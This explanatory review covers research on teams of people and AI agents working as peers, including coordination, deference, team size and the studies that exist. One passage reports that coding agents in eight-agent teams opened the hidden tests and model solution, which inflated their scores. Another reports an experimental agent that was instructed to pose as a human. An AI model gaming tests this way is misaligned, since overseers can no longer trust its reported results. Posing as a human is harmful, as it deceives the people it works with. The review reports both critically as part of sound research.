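# Teams of people and AI agents working as peers: coordination and deference

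## What makes a team of people and AI agents a team of peers

In a mixed team of people and AI agents, software does part of the shared work alongside several people. Suppose two researchers at a housing charity, Maya and Tom, have three weeks to write a report on rents in their city. They share a document and a group chat with two AI agents. One agent looks after the data and charts, and the other drafts text and checks references. On Tuesday night the statistics office publishes new rent figures. Without being asked, the data agent finds them, rebuilds the main table and posts a note in the chat. On Wednesday Tom writes that rents doubled in ten years. The drafting agent leaves a comment beside his sentence saying that the table shows a rise of 70 per cent. Maya reads the comment and asks the same agent to find out where Tom's figure came from.

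An AI agent is a system that runs on a language model and uses tools to take actions over several steps. A chatbot that only explains rent law to Tom is not an agent, but the same model becomes one when it can open the spreadsheet, run the calculation and save the result. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also requires agents to explain themselves, keep up a long exchange with the user, and review and improve their own work. Current systems have these traits in varying degrees, so the first definition is easier to apply.

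The report on rents is the team's shared work product, the single output that all members can change and that others use to judge the team. The chat and Tom's private notes do not count. The Financial Express article *Anthropic Claude takes on MS Office, Google Workplace tools with latest update* describes a commercial example, a spreadsheet in which people and the AI system Claude can edit cells at the same time. The program highlights and logs each change Claude makes.

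A peer team is one in which both people and agents may start work, change the product and object to others' changes. Researchers study how many people and agents a task needs, how they should divide it, how they can edit without undoing one another's work, and whose contribution stands when they disagree. Few studies have involved several people and several agents working on one product as peers, so researchers mostly reason from similar cases, such as all-human teams or pairs of one person and one agent.

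### Four questions that test for a peer

Whether an agent is a peer depends on whether the team lets it start work unasked, change the product directly, and object to a person's change, and on whether every member can address it.

The data agent meets the first condition when it rebuilds the table on Tuesday night. The case would be weaker if Maya had told it to check the statistics office every evening, because it would then be acting on her standing order. In commercial products, whether an agent acts unprompted is often a setting. Claude Tag, an agent that the AI company Anthropic offers for the workplace chat service Slack, follows up on stalled threads unprompted only if someone has enabled "ambient" behavior (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Tag*, 2026).

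Direct change is also a matter of degree. If the drafting agent could only send paragraphs for Tom to paste in, Tom would control every word that entered the report, and an approval step has nearly the same effect. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a team can make an agent ask permission before it edits a spreadsheet or sends an email. The agent edits directly only when that setting is off. Slack promises that its agent, Slackbot, runs nothing without a person's approval, so Slackbot falls short of being a peer on this point.

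To object, an agent has to put its disagreement where the team can see it, next to the change in question, but it doesn't need to be able to block the change. The makers' pages cover objecting the least. Anthropic lists keeping people informed, flagging relevant information and following up on quiet threads, none of which involves contesting a colleague's edit. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer example, an agent used within working teams at a large technology company. One of its functions was to flag designs that had drifted from the team's earlier decisions.

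The fourth question distinguishes a colleague from a private helper. Maya and Tom give requests to the same drafting agent, and each can see what the other has asked for. Claude Tag works like this within a Slack channel, where one Claude works with everyone and anyone can pick up the conversation where the last person left it. Cat Wu, who heads product for several of Anthropic's tools, told Fortune (2026) that the company's earlier chat and coding products were "very single player" by comparison. But a user can also send Claude Tag a direct message, and it then replies privately, using that user's own tools. The same software can therefore be a peer in the channel and an assistant in direct messages, so the test has to be applied to each arrangement separately.

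In the assistant arrangement, one person gives commands and the agent responds. Typically the agent recommends something, and the person accepts or rejects it. This is also the arrangement researchers have most often studied as teamwork. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 53 experimental papers on human-AI teams, and Qadri and colleagues read the review as showing that nearly half of that literature uses this arrangement.

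A supervised fleet, in which one person directs many agents, is easier to mistake for a peer team. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) advertises "AI teammates", but the page mostly describes a single user who runs several bots in parallel, with one bot managing the rest. The bots message one another, pass work along in a group chat and ask the person to make judgment calls. They start work and change files, so a fleet can qualify on the first two questions. But it lacks a second person, so nobody has to reconcile Maya's wishes with Tom's, and the only human decisions an agent could object to are those of its own supervisor.

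Several companies placed agents in team chats in 2026. Besides Claude Tag and Slackbot, OpenAI's workspace agents run in ChatGPT and Slack, and Microsoft (2026) brings agents into chats, channels and meetings in its Teams program as "digital teammates". These sources are sales pages, which are good evidence of which settings the products have but not of how well the resulting teams work.

### Peers in the work, unequal in authority

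An agent can qualify as a peer on all four questions and still have no say in the final decision. In the housing report, Maya approves the final text. The drafting agent may tell her that a sentence is wrong, but she can still keep it. Research on deference is a separate topic, which covers how often people in her position give way to an agent and whether they are right to.

Members of human teams also have unequal authority. In *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee of the US National Academies gives the example of an aircraft crew in which one member flies, another navigates and the pilot has the last word. The navigator is still a full member of the crew. The committee considers whether a group is a team to be independent of how control is divided within it. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) agrees that teaming does not make members equal in capability, responsibility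 or authority, and adds the stronger condition that an AI teammate should not take over control of the system from a person.

Hughes and Habli use a classification from the psychology of teams that treats leadership and communication as separate variables. A team may have one member as leader, rotate the role, share it among several members or be led from outside. In a "star" structure, all members exchange messages freely, whereas in a "hub-and-wheel" structure, messages go through one central member. Maya's team has a single leader and a star structure, a combination the classification allows.

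Accountability is harder to share than work. Lou and colleagues point out that an AI system, unlike a human teammate, cannot be entirely responsible for a decision, which leaves it unclear how responsibility divides within the team. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman says in his keynote slides that only humans are legally and morally liable. If the data agent puts a wrong figure into the table overnight and the charity publishes it, Maya and Tom are accountable for the error, even if neither of them saw the figure go in. The agent can therefore damage the product without bearing any consequences, which has no close parallel in a team of people.

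### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Shneiderman is also the leading critic of calling software a teammate. In the book extract *Hitting the Books*, he objects that human teammates and collaborators are very different from computers, and he prefers "tele-bots", which suggests devices under human control. He worries that the word "teammate" will mislead users and then disappoint them. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) quotes his further argument that the metaphor seems to lead designers to imitate human abilities when they could exploit what computers do differently, such as searching huge databases.

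The review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the disagreement back some sixty years, to J. C. R. Licklider's picture of the computer as a colleague and Douglas Engelbart's picture of it as a means of augmenting human ability. According to the review, Shneiderman thinks that designers who picture a teammate build for conversation and shared agency, which makes responsibility ambiguous, while those who picture a "supertool" build for control and predictable results, which keeps responsibility clear.

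Defenders of "teammate" mostly reply that the word claims less than Shneiderman supposes. The National Academies committee observes that people and animals make good teams, so the word doesn't imply that a teammate is human-like or has equal standing. The committee shares part of Shneiderman's worry, since it thinks giving an AI system human-like features is misleading, but it keeps the word because it can then use more than three decades of research on teamwork as guidance. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* reports that other critics object to the examples that advocates of "tool" choose, which tend to be far simpler than the complex, parallel tasks for which people want teammates. Shneiderman's slides support this criticism to some extent, since their supertools include spelling correction, camera controls and text completion.

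Some people who build or study such systems reject the choice between "tool" and "teammate". Bruni et al., writing as practitioners, call the debate "quite sterile" and propose "sidekick". Qadri and colleagues argue that both words mislead. "Tool" implies that a person starts the action, sets its limits and is responsible for the result, which does not describe an agent that files bugs and tags colleagues in them on its own initiative. "Teammate" brings in expectations that depend on human psychology. A human colleague who breaks something feels embarrassed and has a reputation to lose, but an agent does not. Qadri and colleagues suggest treating agents as a new kind of "non-human organizational actor".

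No experiment in these exchanges compares how teams perform under each word, so they remain arguments about meaning and design. They mix two separate issues. The first is what the agent may do in the work, which can be determined with the four questions whichever word a company uses to market it. The second is who is responsible for the outcome. Shneiderman's point about that seems right, and the defenders of "teammate" mostly do not contest it. In "peer team", "peer" describes only what the agent may do in the work, not its mind, feelings or rank.

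### Four ideas from research on human teams

The National Academies define a team as an interdependent group whose members have their own roles and come together for a particular goal. Interdependence means that one member's result depends on what others do. Hughes and Habli distinguish four kinds. Interdependence is pooled when all four members of a team write separate chapters and bind them together. It is sequential when one member must act before another can, as when Tom cannot write the chapter on rent arrears until the data agent has finished the arrears table. It is reciprocal when two members go back and forth, as when Maya and the drafting agent pass a section between them. It is intensive when everyone works on the summary at once and each change alters what the others should write next. A peer team can work in any of these ways, but the intensive kind probably gives it the most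 trouble.

Process loss is the gap between what a team's members could achieve together and what the team does achieve. If Maya and the drafting agent both spend Thursday rewriting the same chapter, the team loses one of the two versions. The National Academies describe a case involving a three-member crew, one of them software, that controlled a remotely piloted aircraft. The software could communicate with its human crewmates in restricted natural language, but it did not anticipate what information they would need. They had to ask for it, which delayed the processing of targets. The people then adopted the software's habits, and coordination broke down across the whole crew. The study involved real people, but the software was older than today's language-model agents, and a crew processing targets does not have several members editing one text.

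A shared mental model is the understanding of the task and of one another that team members have in common. For instance, Maya and Tom both know that yellow cells in the spreadsheet hold estimates. An agent that doesn't know this will quote an estimate in the report as a settled figure. The National Academies report that in all-human teams, similar and accurate mental models help members work together and so perform better. The committee adds that nobody yet knows whether models of human teaming suit teams that include AI.

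A hidden profile is a group decision in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. For example, a team of four might favour the Northside district for a case study because they all believe it keeps good records. But only Maya knows that Northside's council refuses interviews, only Tom knows that the Eastside council welcomes them, and only the data agent has found that half of Northside's records are out of date. If they don't share these facts, each of them could defend Northside in good faith and the team would choose badly.

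### Observability, predictability and directability

Engineers who design software for mixed teams ask three things of an artificial member. One is observability, which means that others can see its status, its intentions and what it knows. If Maya opens the document on Wednesday and finds new numbers with no trace of where they came from, the data agent has not met this requirement, even if the numbers are good. Claude Tag logs everything the agent has done and who requested it, but Anthropic describes this as a log for administrators. People in the channel can see what the agent is working on, which matters more to a colleague.

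Predictability means that others can rely on the agent when they plan their own work. The aircraft crew lacked it because people could not count on information arriving before they asked. Predictability is also in tension with the first of the four questions, because an agent that starts work unasked is harder to plan around than one that waits. Maya and Tom can accept the overnight table if they know that the data agent updates figures and never changes the conclusions.

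Directability applies in both directions, so people must be able to direct the agent and the agent must be able to direct them, for example by asking Tom for the source of his claim that rents doubled. When a team includes several people, someone must also decide whose request comes first, a problem that doesn't arise with a single user. For example, Maya might tell the drafting agent to shorten the chapter while Tom tells it to add examples.

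## Which kinds of team have been studied and which have not

Most experiments on human-AI teams put only one person in each team, so conflicting requests like Maya's and Tom's could not arise. The results may still help the housing charity, but how much depends on how closely the experimental team resembles Maya's. Six features cover most of the difference: the number of people, the number of agents, whether the people are real, whether the agents may act unasked, whether the team makes one shared product, and how long the team lasts. Maya's team has two real people and two agents that may act unasked, and it has three weeks to make one report.

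### Applying the six questions

The number of people and the number of agents matter separately. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests 26 language models in scenarios where one agent serves several users with different roles and levels of authority. This is relevant to Maya and Tom's conflicting requests, but a test with one agent can't show two agents undoing each other's edits. In *DocuTeam* (2026), several agents discuss a document with one person and can join in uninvited. The 20 participants apparently worked one at a time, so the agents never received conflicting requests from different people. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) compares groups of three or six agents with groups of people and includes no mixed teams.

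A simulated participant is a language model that plays a human team member in an experiment. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, ran 1,482 sessions in which simulated participants worked with AI in a shared workspace. A paper's description of its teams does not always show whether the people were simulated. For example, the subtitle of *Worse Together* (2026) refers to multi-user, multi-agent teams, but in this literature a "user" may be a person or a language model.

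Readers often have to infer from the task whether agents could act without being asked. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), 13 people each revised a multi-agent system's plans to reach correct answers, so the people mostly took the initiative.

Two of the larger studies differ in whether the people and the agent made a shared product. *Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people made advertisements in pairs, either with another person or with an AI agent. Qadri and colleagues studied an agent at Google that helped more than 20 existing teams with scheduling, bug reports and messages for five months, but the teams and the agent did not produce a single shared output.

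The table applies the questions to ten studies. Three of them come from the review by Hughes and Habli.

| Study | People | Real people? | Agents | May agents act unasked? | One shared product? | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ju and Aral, advertising pairs | 1 or 2 | Yes | 1 or none | Not specified | Yes, advertisements | One session |
| Qadri and colleagues, workplace agent | Whole work teams | Yes | 1 per team | Yes | No | Five months |
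| Hughes and Habli, student coursework | 6–8 | Yes | 1 | No, it answers prompts | Yes, coursework | A course project |
| Hughes and Habli, quiz teams | 3–4 | Yes | 1 | No, it answers each question | Partly, a joint answer | One quiz |
| Hughes and Habli, reconnaissance crews | 1 or 2 | Yes | 2 or 1 | Within its role | Partly, a set of photographs | A set of missions |
| *DocuTeam* | 1, apparently | Yes | Several | Yes | Yes, a document | Study sessions |
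| *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* | 1 | Yes | Several | Mostly no, the person steers | Yes, a plan and its answer | 70–171 minutes |
| Kotalwar and colleagues | Varies | No | At least 1 | In some sessions, only with approval | Yes, in a shared workspace | Simulated sessions |
| *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* | Several | No | 1 | Not specified | No | Test scenarios |
| *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* | None in the agent teams | – | 3 or 6 | – | No, separate ideas | Single tasks |

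No row in the table combines several real people, several agents that work as their peers, and one shared product. The wider literature has almost no such studies either. Searches for 2026 studies found some that come close, such as *DocuTeam* and Kotalwar and colleagues' work on simulated teams, but no confirmed case. The searches may have missed one, since researchers also call the field "human-agent" and "human-autonomy" teaming.

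### What the reviews counted

Hughes and Habli searched three databases for papers up to April 2025 with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. The 53 papers they kept contained 54 studies. In 34 papers, the team was one person and one AI system. Seven papers had two people with one AI system, six had one person with two AI systems, and six had a larger group of people with one AI system. None had several people working with several AI systems.

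Hughes and Habli's review put 18 of its 54 studies, about a third, in the assistant group. Qadri and colleagues give the share as "nearly half". They could have included another six studies in which a person in charge went back and forth with one AI system, which would bring the total to 24, or 44 per cent.

The roles matter more for peer teams than that percentage does. AI members advised others in 32 studies and managed others in two, while people managed in 20 and advised in four. The reviewers found no study in which people and AI intentionally held opposing views. Participants could still disagree with a recommendation, but nobody designed a team around an agent that contests a colleague's work. The most common goal, in 20 papers, was to win a game. The coursework study in the table comes closest to Maya's report because its students drafted text together over a longer period, but its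 AI system only answered prompts.

Hughes and Habli conclude that findings from one type of team are unlikely to transfer to another. For example, in two of the studies they reviewed, a person and an AI system play the football video game *Rocket League* as equals. They doubt that a lesson about shared leadership from those studies would help a person who accepts or rejects an AI system's labels for photographs. The warning is sensible, but it is based on differences in how researchers set up the teams. The review did not compare results across types of team, so it doesn't show which findings fail to transfer.

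A broader review found the same gap. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, used a much wider set of search terms and covered 133 studies from 2007 to 2024, all with real participants. They call research on teams with several people and several agents "limited". Their example is a team of two people and three agents, which Jung and colleagues designed for a different purpose, to study backchanneling, the small signals listeners give to show that they are following.

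Wang and colleagues note that most studies with one person and several agents treat the agents as technical infrastructure, not as separate members of the team. We may therefore learn little about how a team of six works from a study with one person and five agents. They also found that researchers concentrate on assigning roles and working together, and rarely study how a team forms or how it improves over a long period.

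Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, looked for studies of teams with agents built on language models. They judged the empirical research so scarce that they widened their search to any collaboration between a person and a language model, which gave them 93 papers by July 2025. The research was scarce partly because such agents were new, and their example, OpenAI's Operator, had come out only in January 2025.

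The emphasis on small teams is older than language-model agents. Later papers often take their definition of a human-AI team from a 2022 review of "human-autonomy teaming" by O'Neill and colleagues. As Yurrita and colleagues summarise it, an artificial member needs at least partial autonomy (level 5 or higher on the scale used in the review), which excludes software that merely carries out instructions. The definition requires only one person and one such agent, so a pair counts as a full team, and pairs are much cheaper to study than larger teams.

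### Synthetic crew members, games and hidden people

The aircraft crew that the National Academies describe belongs to a line of research in which software takes one job in a small crew. Hughes and Habli describe one such experiment, in which a crew of three flew simulated missions to photograph targets. An AI navigator drew up the flight plan, supplied the points along the route and confirmed the photographs. A human pilot and a human photographer between them controlled the aircraft, gave target airspeeds and altitudes, and took the pictures. No member could do another's job, and each led their own part of the mission. All three worked in separate places and could message each other freely. The researchers also ran crews of one person and two AI systems, so they could vary the share of software without changing the size of the crew.

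This experiment had real people, an artificial member with its own job, and a result that depended on everyone. But no crew had several people and several AI systems at once. Crew members also had separate jobs, such as navigating and taking photographs, so they could not overwrite each other's work. Maya's team will have that problem every day, because the drafting agent can rewrite Tom's paragraph.

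Games let AI team members do more, and agents in them constantly act without being asked. In one study, a person played the space battle game *Netrek* with five to seven AI teammates, which controlled their own ships and could attack without being asked. They also captured planets, which the person did not do. But games lack a product that members keep revising, such as a text whose wording they must agree on. In *Rocket League*, for example, a goal stands once someone has scored it.

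In a third approach, called a Wizard of Oz study, a person secretly plays the agent. Qadri and colleagues cite two flight-simulator studies from 2026 that used it, one by Duan and colleagues and one by Schelble and colleagues. Researchers can use this method to control exactly how the teammate behaves and to learn how people treat a teammate they believe to be artificial. They can't use it to study the mistakes that real agents make, because the hidden person understands the situation as a person does.

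### Why the gap has lasted

Until recently, researchers who wanted several people and several agents in one live session had to build most of the software themselves. Ju and Aral write that it had to bring participants together at the same moment, route their messages, manage the shared work, and include agents that could both speak and act. Existing platforms met some of these requirements. In Ju and Aral's comparison, the widely used platforms oTree and Empirica have no built-in AI agents, while Deliberate Lab has agents in group chats but only partial support for a shared workspace.

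The agents were also a problem because most existing systems implicitly serve a single user and treat that user's instructions as the only authority, according to *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. A researcher who had such an agent work with both Maya and Tom would be testing it under conditions its makers didn't design it for.

Recruiting whole teams is also expensive. An experiment with 100 teams of three people needs 300 participants but yields only 100 team results, and if one person fails to appear, the other two can't start. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues, 2025) mentions further obstacles in real workplaces, including access, unpredictable conditions and ethical limits on what researchers may observe. Researchers also can't realistically make an organisation repeat the same project with a different team to see what would have changed.

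Online recruitment avoids some of these difficulties by bringing strangers together for a short session. Qadri and colleagues object that such groups have no shared history and no future together. Two strangers who will never meet again may not care who gets credit for a paragraph, and they have had no time to learn which of an agent's habits they can rely on. This probably matters less for questions such as whether two agents duplicate each other's edits than for questions about trust.

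Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems*, reviewed agents for scientific research and found that most give people supervisory jobs, such as setting the question and checking and approving the work. They suggest that incentives favour work on autonomy, while the cost of human studies discourages rigorous evaluation.

### Running a mixed team on Pairit

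Pairit, Ju and Aral's platform, solves much of the software problem. Suppose a researcher wants teams of two people and two agents to write a short report on rents. She starts with one text file that lists the pages participants will see, the team size, each agent's model and instructions, and who may edit the document. Pairit checks the file for errors, such as a button that leads to a missing page, then turns it into a map of the experiment and gives her a link to send to participants.

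When people open the link, they give consent and can answer survey questions. They then wait in a queue until enough others have arrived. If the wait is too long, Pairit can send them to a solo task or a final survey. Once a group is complete, its members move together to a page that can show a chat beside a shared document. The researcher can have Pairit randomly assign groups to different conditions, such as one where agents may edit the document and another where they may only comment on it in the chat.

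Each agent becomes active when it enters the chat, after every message from a participant, or after a set number of messages. The researcher can also make an agent check whether a reply is needed before it responds. An active agent can write in the document, change the stored state of the session, or end the discussion. Pairit records the time of each message and document change, along with its content, so the researcher can reconstruct who changed what.

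These triggers let an agent contribute without a direct request, but they all depend on the chat. They may not cover the data agent that finds new rent figures at night, when nobody is writing. One template has an agent step in when discussion stalls, which is somewhat closer to independent action.

Pairit accepts any number of people and agents, but all the deployments that Ju and Aral report involved pairs. They include the advertising experiment, which had 2,234 participants and ran on an earlier version of the system, and AI-assisted negotiations between two people, which had 2,500 participants. The platform has therefore handled many simultaneous sessions, but no one has yet published a demonstration of the larger mixed teams it permits. Ju and Aral co-founded the company that develops Pairit, so independent use would be better evidence than their account.

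The remaining obstacles are mostly outside the software. Researchers still have to recruit participants, obtain ethical approval, pay for access to the language models and arrange hosting. If a company withdraws a model, another laboratory may be unable to repeat the study even with the original file. Researchers can use Pairit to put four strangers into a session, but those strangers won't have a working history like Maya and Tom's.

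### What simulated participants can stand in for

Simulated participants remove the waiting and most of the recruitment cost, so a researcher can compare many more arrangements than with people. They can help find faults in a procedure, such as an approval step where every session gets stuck. They can also test how a rule works when everyone follows it. Kotalwar and colleagues did this when they varied the make-up of teams and added a shared memory and steps that required approval from a designated member. Ju and Aral are developing simulated pilots that would run from the same file as the live experiment, so that researchers could compare the two directly.

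It is still unclear how well such results carry over to people. Almutairi and colleagues built a system in which simulated team members have personalities, memories and backstories, and checked it against a rescue mission that real teams had carried out. That is a better test than asking whether the conversations look natural, but one rescue scenario is a narrow basis for trusting simulations of office work. They write that the known weaknesses of language models in such simulations include inconsistent reasoning, a poor grasp of social norms and a tendency to drift out of an assigned role.

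The choice between simulated and real people therefore depends on the question. If two agents overwrite each other's paragraphs because the document has no locks, simulated people can probably reveal the problem. They provide much weaker evidence about effort, embarrassment, or trust that builds up over weeks. Deference is the hardest to study this way, because it concerns a person's willingness to give up their own judgment. When a language model plays Tom and accepts the drafting agent's correction, the experiment measures how one model responds to another, and both may be the same model with different instructions. Researchers need real people in Tom's position to find out how often they defer to an agent that is wrong.

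## Choosing how many people and agents to put on a task

A team should take on another member, human or agent, if the improvement to the product is worth more than the money and time the member takes. That includes the time everyone else spends keeping the newcomer informed. Across the team, this time can grow as fast as the number of pairs of members. A team of n members has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each member can pair with n − 1 others and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. Maya and Tom's team of two people and two agents has 6 pairs, while a team of four people and four agents has 28.

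The formula gives every link the same weight, but a link between two agents uses only computing time, while a link involving a person takes up somebody's attention. In the team of eight, 6 links are between agents and 22 involve at least one person. A new member adds one link to each existing member, so a fifth member would add four links to Maya's team. All four would take up a person's time if the newcomer were a person, but only the links to Maya and Tom would if it were an agent.

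### More agents than the work can use

The formula counts possible links, but a team may not use them all. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded every message in 1,902 runs in which AI agents wrote small programs without any people taking part. For one task, they split a program's specification into four parts and distributed them among the agents, who then had to share information. Teams of two sent an average of 6.1 messages, teams of four sent 28.5, and teams of eight sent 71.3.

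The number of pairs rose faster, from 1 to 6 to 28, so the average pair exchanged about six messages in the smallest team and two and a half in the largest. Much of the growth in messages came from an early round when agents first contacted each other. On a longer task, teams of eight and teams of 16 both sent about 47 messages, because the agents increasingly wrote to the whole team at once. Writing to everyone would be less attractive with people in the team, since Maya and Tom would have to read every announcement.

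The teams in the four-part task succeeded in all ten runs at each size, so larger teams had no higher success rate. The perfect score at eight agents may overstate those teams' ability, because the agents could access the hidden tests and the model solution, and many of the eight-agent teams opened them.

In an eight-agent team on a four-part task, four agents have no part of the specification. These agents sent 62 per cent of the messages, an average of 13.7 each against 8.4 for the agents that held a part. Destefanis and Aste explain that an agent that holds nothing has to ask the others for everything. Maya could cause the same problem by adding a third agent to help when the data agent and the drafting agent already cover the work, and some of its questions would go to people.

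Large teams can fail even when every agent has a part. Destefanis and Aste also set an eight-step invoice calculation. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten, but teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten. In the teams of eight, one agent had instructions to pass on the tax unrounded, and the next to round everything at the end. The agents discussed rounding in every run but never settled it. In the smaller teams, a single agent had both steps and reconciled them.

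These numbers come from one model and artificial tasks, and they vary a good deal between runs. In the most extreme case, the average number of messages fell from 31.4 to 2.0 when Destefanis and Aste collected data on the same set-up a second time. The reason the idle agents sent so many messages is more likely to apply to other teams than the exact percentages are.

### Replacing a colleague with an agent

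The most detailed experiment on people and agents making a shared product used teams of only two, so it compares an agent with a human colleague but does not test the effect of adding a member to a team. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) gives the full results. The experiment randomly assigned each of 2,234 participants in the United States a partner, either a person or an agent. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, with a chance of a $100 prize that depended on the number and quality of the advertisements. The partners wrote the text together, chose or generated an image, and talked in a chat. They made 11,024 advertisements in all.

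The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Every ten seconds, the software prompted it to decide whether to act. It could send a message, edit any of the text, select or generate an image, or wait, but it could not submit an advertisement. Its instructions were to pose as a human and to take no action without consulting its partner. It could start a conversation or make a suggestion unasked, but it was supposed to get consent before changing anything, so it was not quite a peer. Despite the instruction to pose as a human, 94.5 per cent of its partners recognised it as AI, on Ju and Aral's measure.

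#### Output per worker and output per team

The experiment's best-known result is that human-AI teams made 50 per cent more advertisements per worker. Ju and Aral count only people as workers, so a human-AI pair has one worker and a human pair has two. On average, a person with an agent submitted about 5.78 advertisements, and a person with a human partner submitted 3.85. Counted by team, however, human-AI pairs made 24 per cent fewer advertisements than human pairs (5.78 compared with 7.62).

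The relevant figure depends on what is scarce. Suppose the charity needs advertisements and has two people free for 40 minutes. At these rates, they would make about 7.6 as a pair, or about 11.6 in total if each worked with an agent instead. But if the charity has only one team and replaces Tom with an agent, it will get fewer advertisements. These outputs can also be added only because advertisements are separate items, whereas Maya and Tom could not each write a report on rents and add the two together.

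No one in the experiment worked alone, so it is hard to judge how much the agent contributed. A person alone might also have made 5.8 advertisements in 40 minutes. If so, the agent added nothing to the quantity, and the result shows only that two people who have to agree produce less per head than one. Both partners in a human pair had to confirm each submission, while the agent had no say in submitting. Ju and Aral cite earlier studies in which people worked faster with AI than alone, and conclude that the agent partly substitutes for a human colleague. That is plausible, but their own data cannot show how much of a colleague's work it replaces.

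Ju and Aral's analysis also favours the human pairs because it excludes 83 of them, about 14 per cent, in which one partner dropped out or ran out of time. A manager who assigns two people to a job can't exclude such cases.

#### Messages, quality and sameness

People working with an agent sent 62 per cent more messages than people working with a human partner. More of these messages concerned the task, and fewer were social or emotional. People with an agent also made 62 per cent fewer direct edits to the text and left 58 per cent of the text work to their partner, compared with an average of 50 per cent in human pairs. Ju and Aral describe this as people directing the agent, not collaborating with it as a peer. The agent saved people typing, but some of the saved effort went into instructing it.

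A separate group of people rated the advertisements on a seven-point scale. Text from human-AI pairs scored about 0.33 points higher than text from human pairs, but images from human-AI pairs scored 0.13 points lower. Raters thought they were equally likely to click on ads from either kind of pair. The image result may not last, since Ju and Aral expect AI to get better at choosing and designing images.

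The human-AI advertisements were also more alike. Ju and Aral measured this by converting the text of each advertisement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating its distance from the average for its group. People who left more of the work to the agent produced more typical advertisements. This hurts a campaign that needs twenty different ideas more than it hurts a team that needs a single clear report.

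Ju and Aral then ran nearly 2,000 of the advertisements on the social media platform X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks. The type of team made no detectable difference to the cost of a click, the share of viewers who clicked, or the time they spent on the report. Ads with better text got slightly more clicks and ads with better images got cheaper ones, and Ju and Aral think these two effects cancelled out. The test only partly supports this, because their analysis of clicks holds the ratings of text and images constant and so does not estimate the full difference between the two types of team.

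### Adding a second person when the first already has AI

Unlike the advertising study, an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble included people working alone. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that 791 of the company's professionals spent a day in 2024 developing an idea for a real need in their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert evaluators scored the proposals without knowing who had made them or how.

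The AI in this experiment was a chat tool that ran mainly on GPT-4. Participants asked it questions and decided what to do with the answers. It could not join the discussion or change the proposal, so it was neither an agent nor a peer.

| Who worked on the proposal | Gain in average quality over one person without AI | Share of proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | – | 5.8% |
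| Two people without AI | 0.245 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.373 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 0.392 | 15.0% |

The gains are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. A gain of 0.373 meant a score about 10 per cent higher.

A second person raised the average quality by 0.245 when nobody had AI, but by only 0.019 when the first person had it. Each gain in the table has a standard error of 0.11 to 0.12, so adding a second person to someone with AI may have made a moderate difference, but the average showed no sign of one. AI also helped pairs less than individuals. It raised a pair's score by 0.147, which could easily be chance.

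*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a pair with AI as a team of three, with diminishing returns from each extra member. The second person's knowledge probably explains the results better than the number of members does. Without AI, researchers working alone tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, that difference disappeared, so the tool supplied some of what a partner from the other department would have brought. Experience also mattered. Among staff who seldom developed products, pairs without AI did hardly better than individuals without AI (0.02), while individuals with AI gained 0.32.

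If this carries over to the housing report, Maya should ask what knowledge a third person would bring that the current members and a language model lack. Someone who can write clearly about rents in general may add little. She would probably gain more from a person who has spent years talking with the city's tenants, because the model has no access to those conversations.

#### The case for pairs in the top tenth

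In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, pairs with AI produced the largest share of outstanding proposals. The paper takes this as a reason for some companies to keep people in teams, since one exceptional idea can be worth more than many good ones. The evidence is tentative because the gap between pairs with AI and individuals with AI falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The comparison also doesn't account for a pair using two people's time for the day. Two people who work separately with AI make two proposals, each with a 7.7 per cent chance of reaching the top tenth. If the two results are independent, the chance that at least one reaches it is 1 − 0.923², or 14.8 per cent. A pair with AI has a 15.0 per cent chance. With the same number of people, pairing therefore has almost no advantage, provided that somebody can tell which of the two separate proposals is better.

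Human pairs seemed to be good at picking the better idea. In the experiment, each participant or pair generated five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so only about 37 per cent of the time. The AI users still produced better proposals because their ideas were better to begin with. A team could therefore let members draft separately with AI and then meet to choose, though the experiment didn't test this. This approach suits an outline or a summary better than a whole report.

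The pairs were mostly strangers who met online for a single day, so the second person may have looked less useful than a familiar colleague would.

### When the work feels easier but the product is no better

In the advertising experiment, the agent took a colleague's place. Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models*, kept both people and put AI into their conversation. Forty pairs of students researched four topics, such as air pollution and childhood autism, over Slack. Each pair used a different kind of search help for each topic:

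- ordinary Google searches outside the chat
- a program that posted lists of search results in the chat
- a chatbot that answered from what its model had learned in training
- an agent that read the conversation, searched the web and answered with sources.

Students had to address the programs in the chat by name. The web-searching agent could ask what a request meant, but it did not start work unasked. The study put several real people and an AI system in one conversation, but each student wrote a separate report after up to 20 minutes of searching and discussion.

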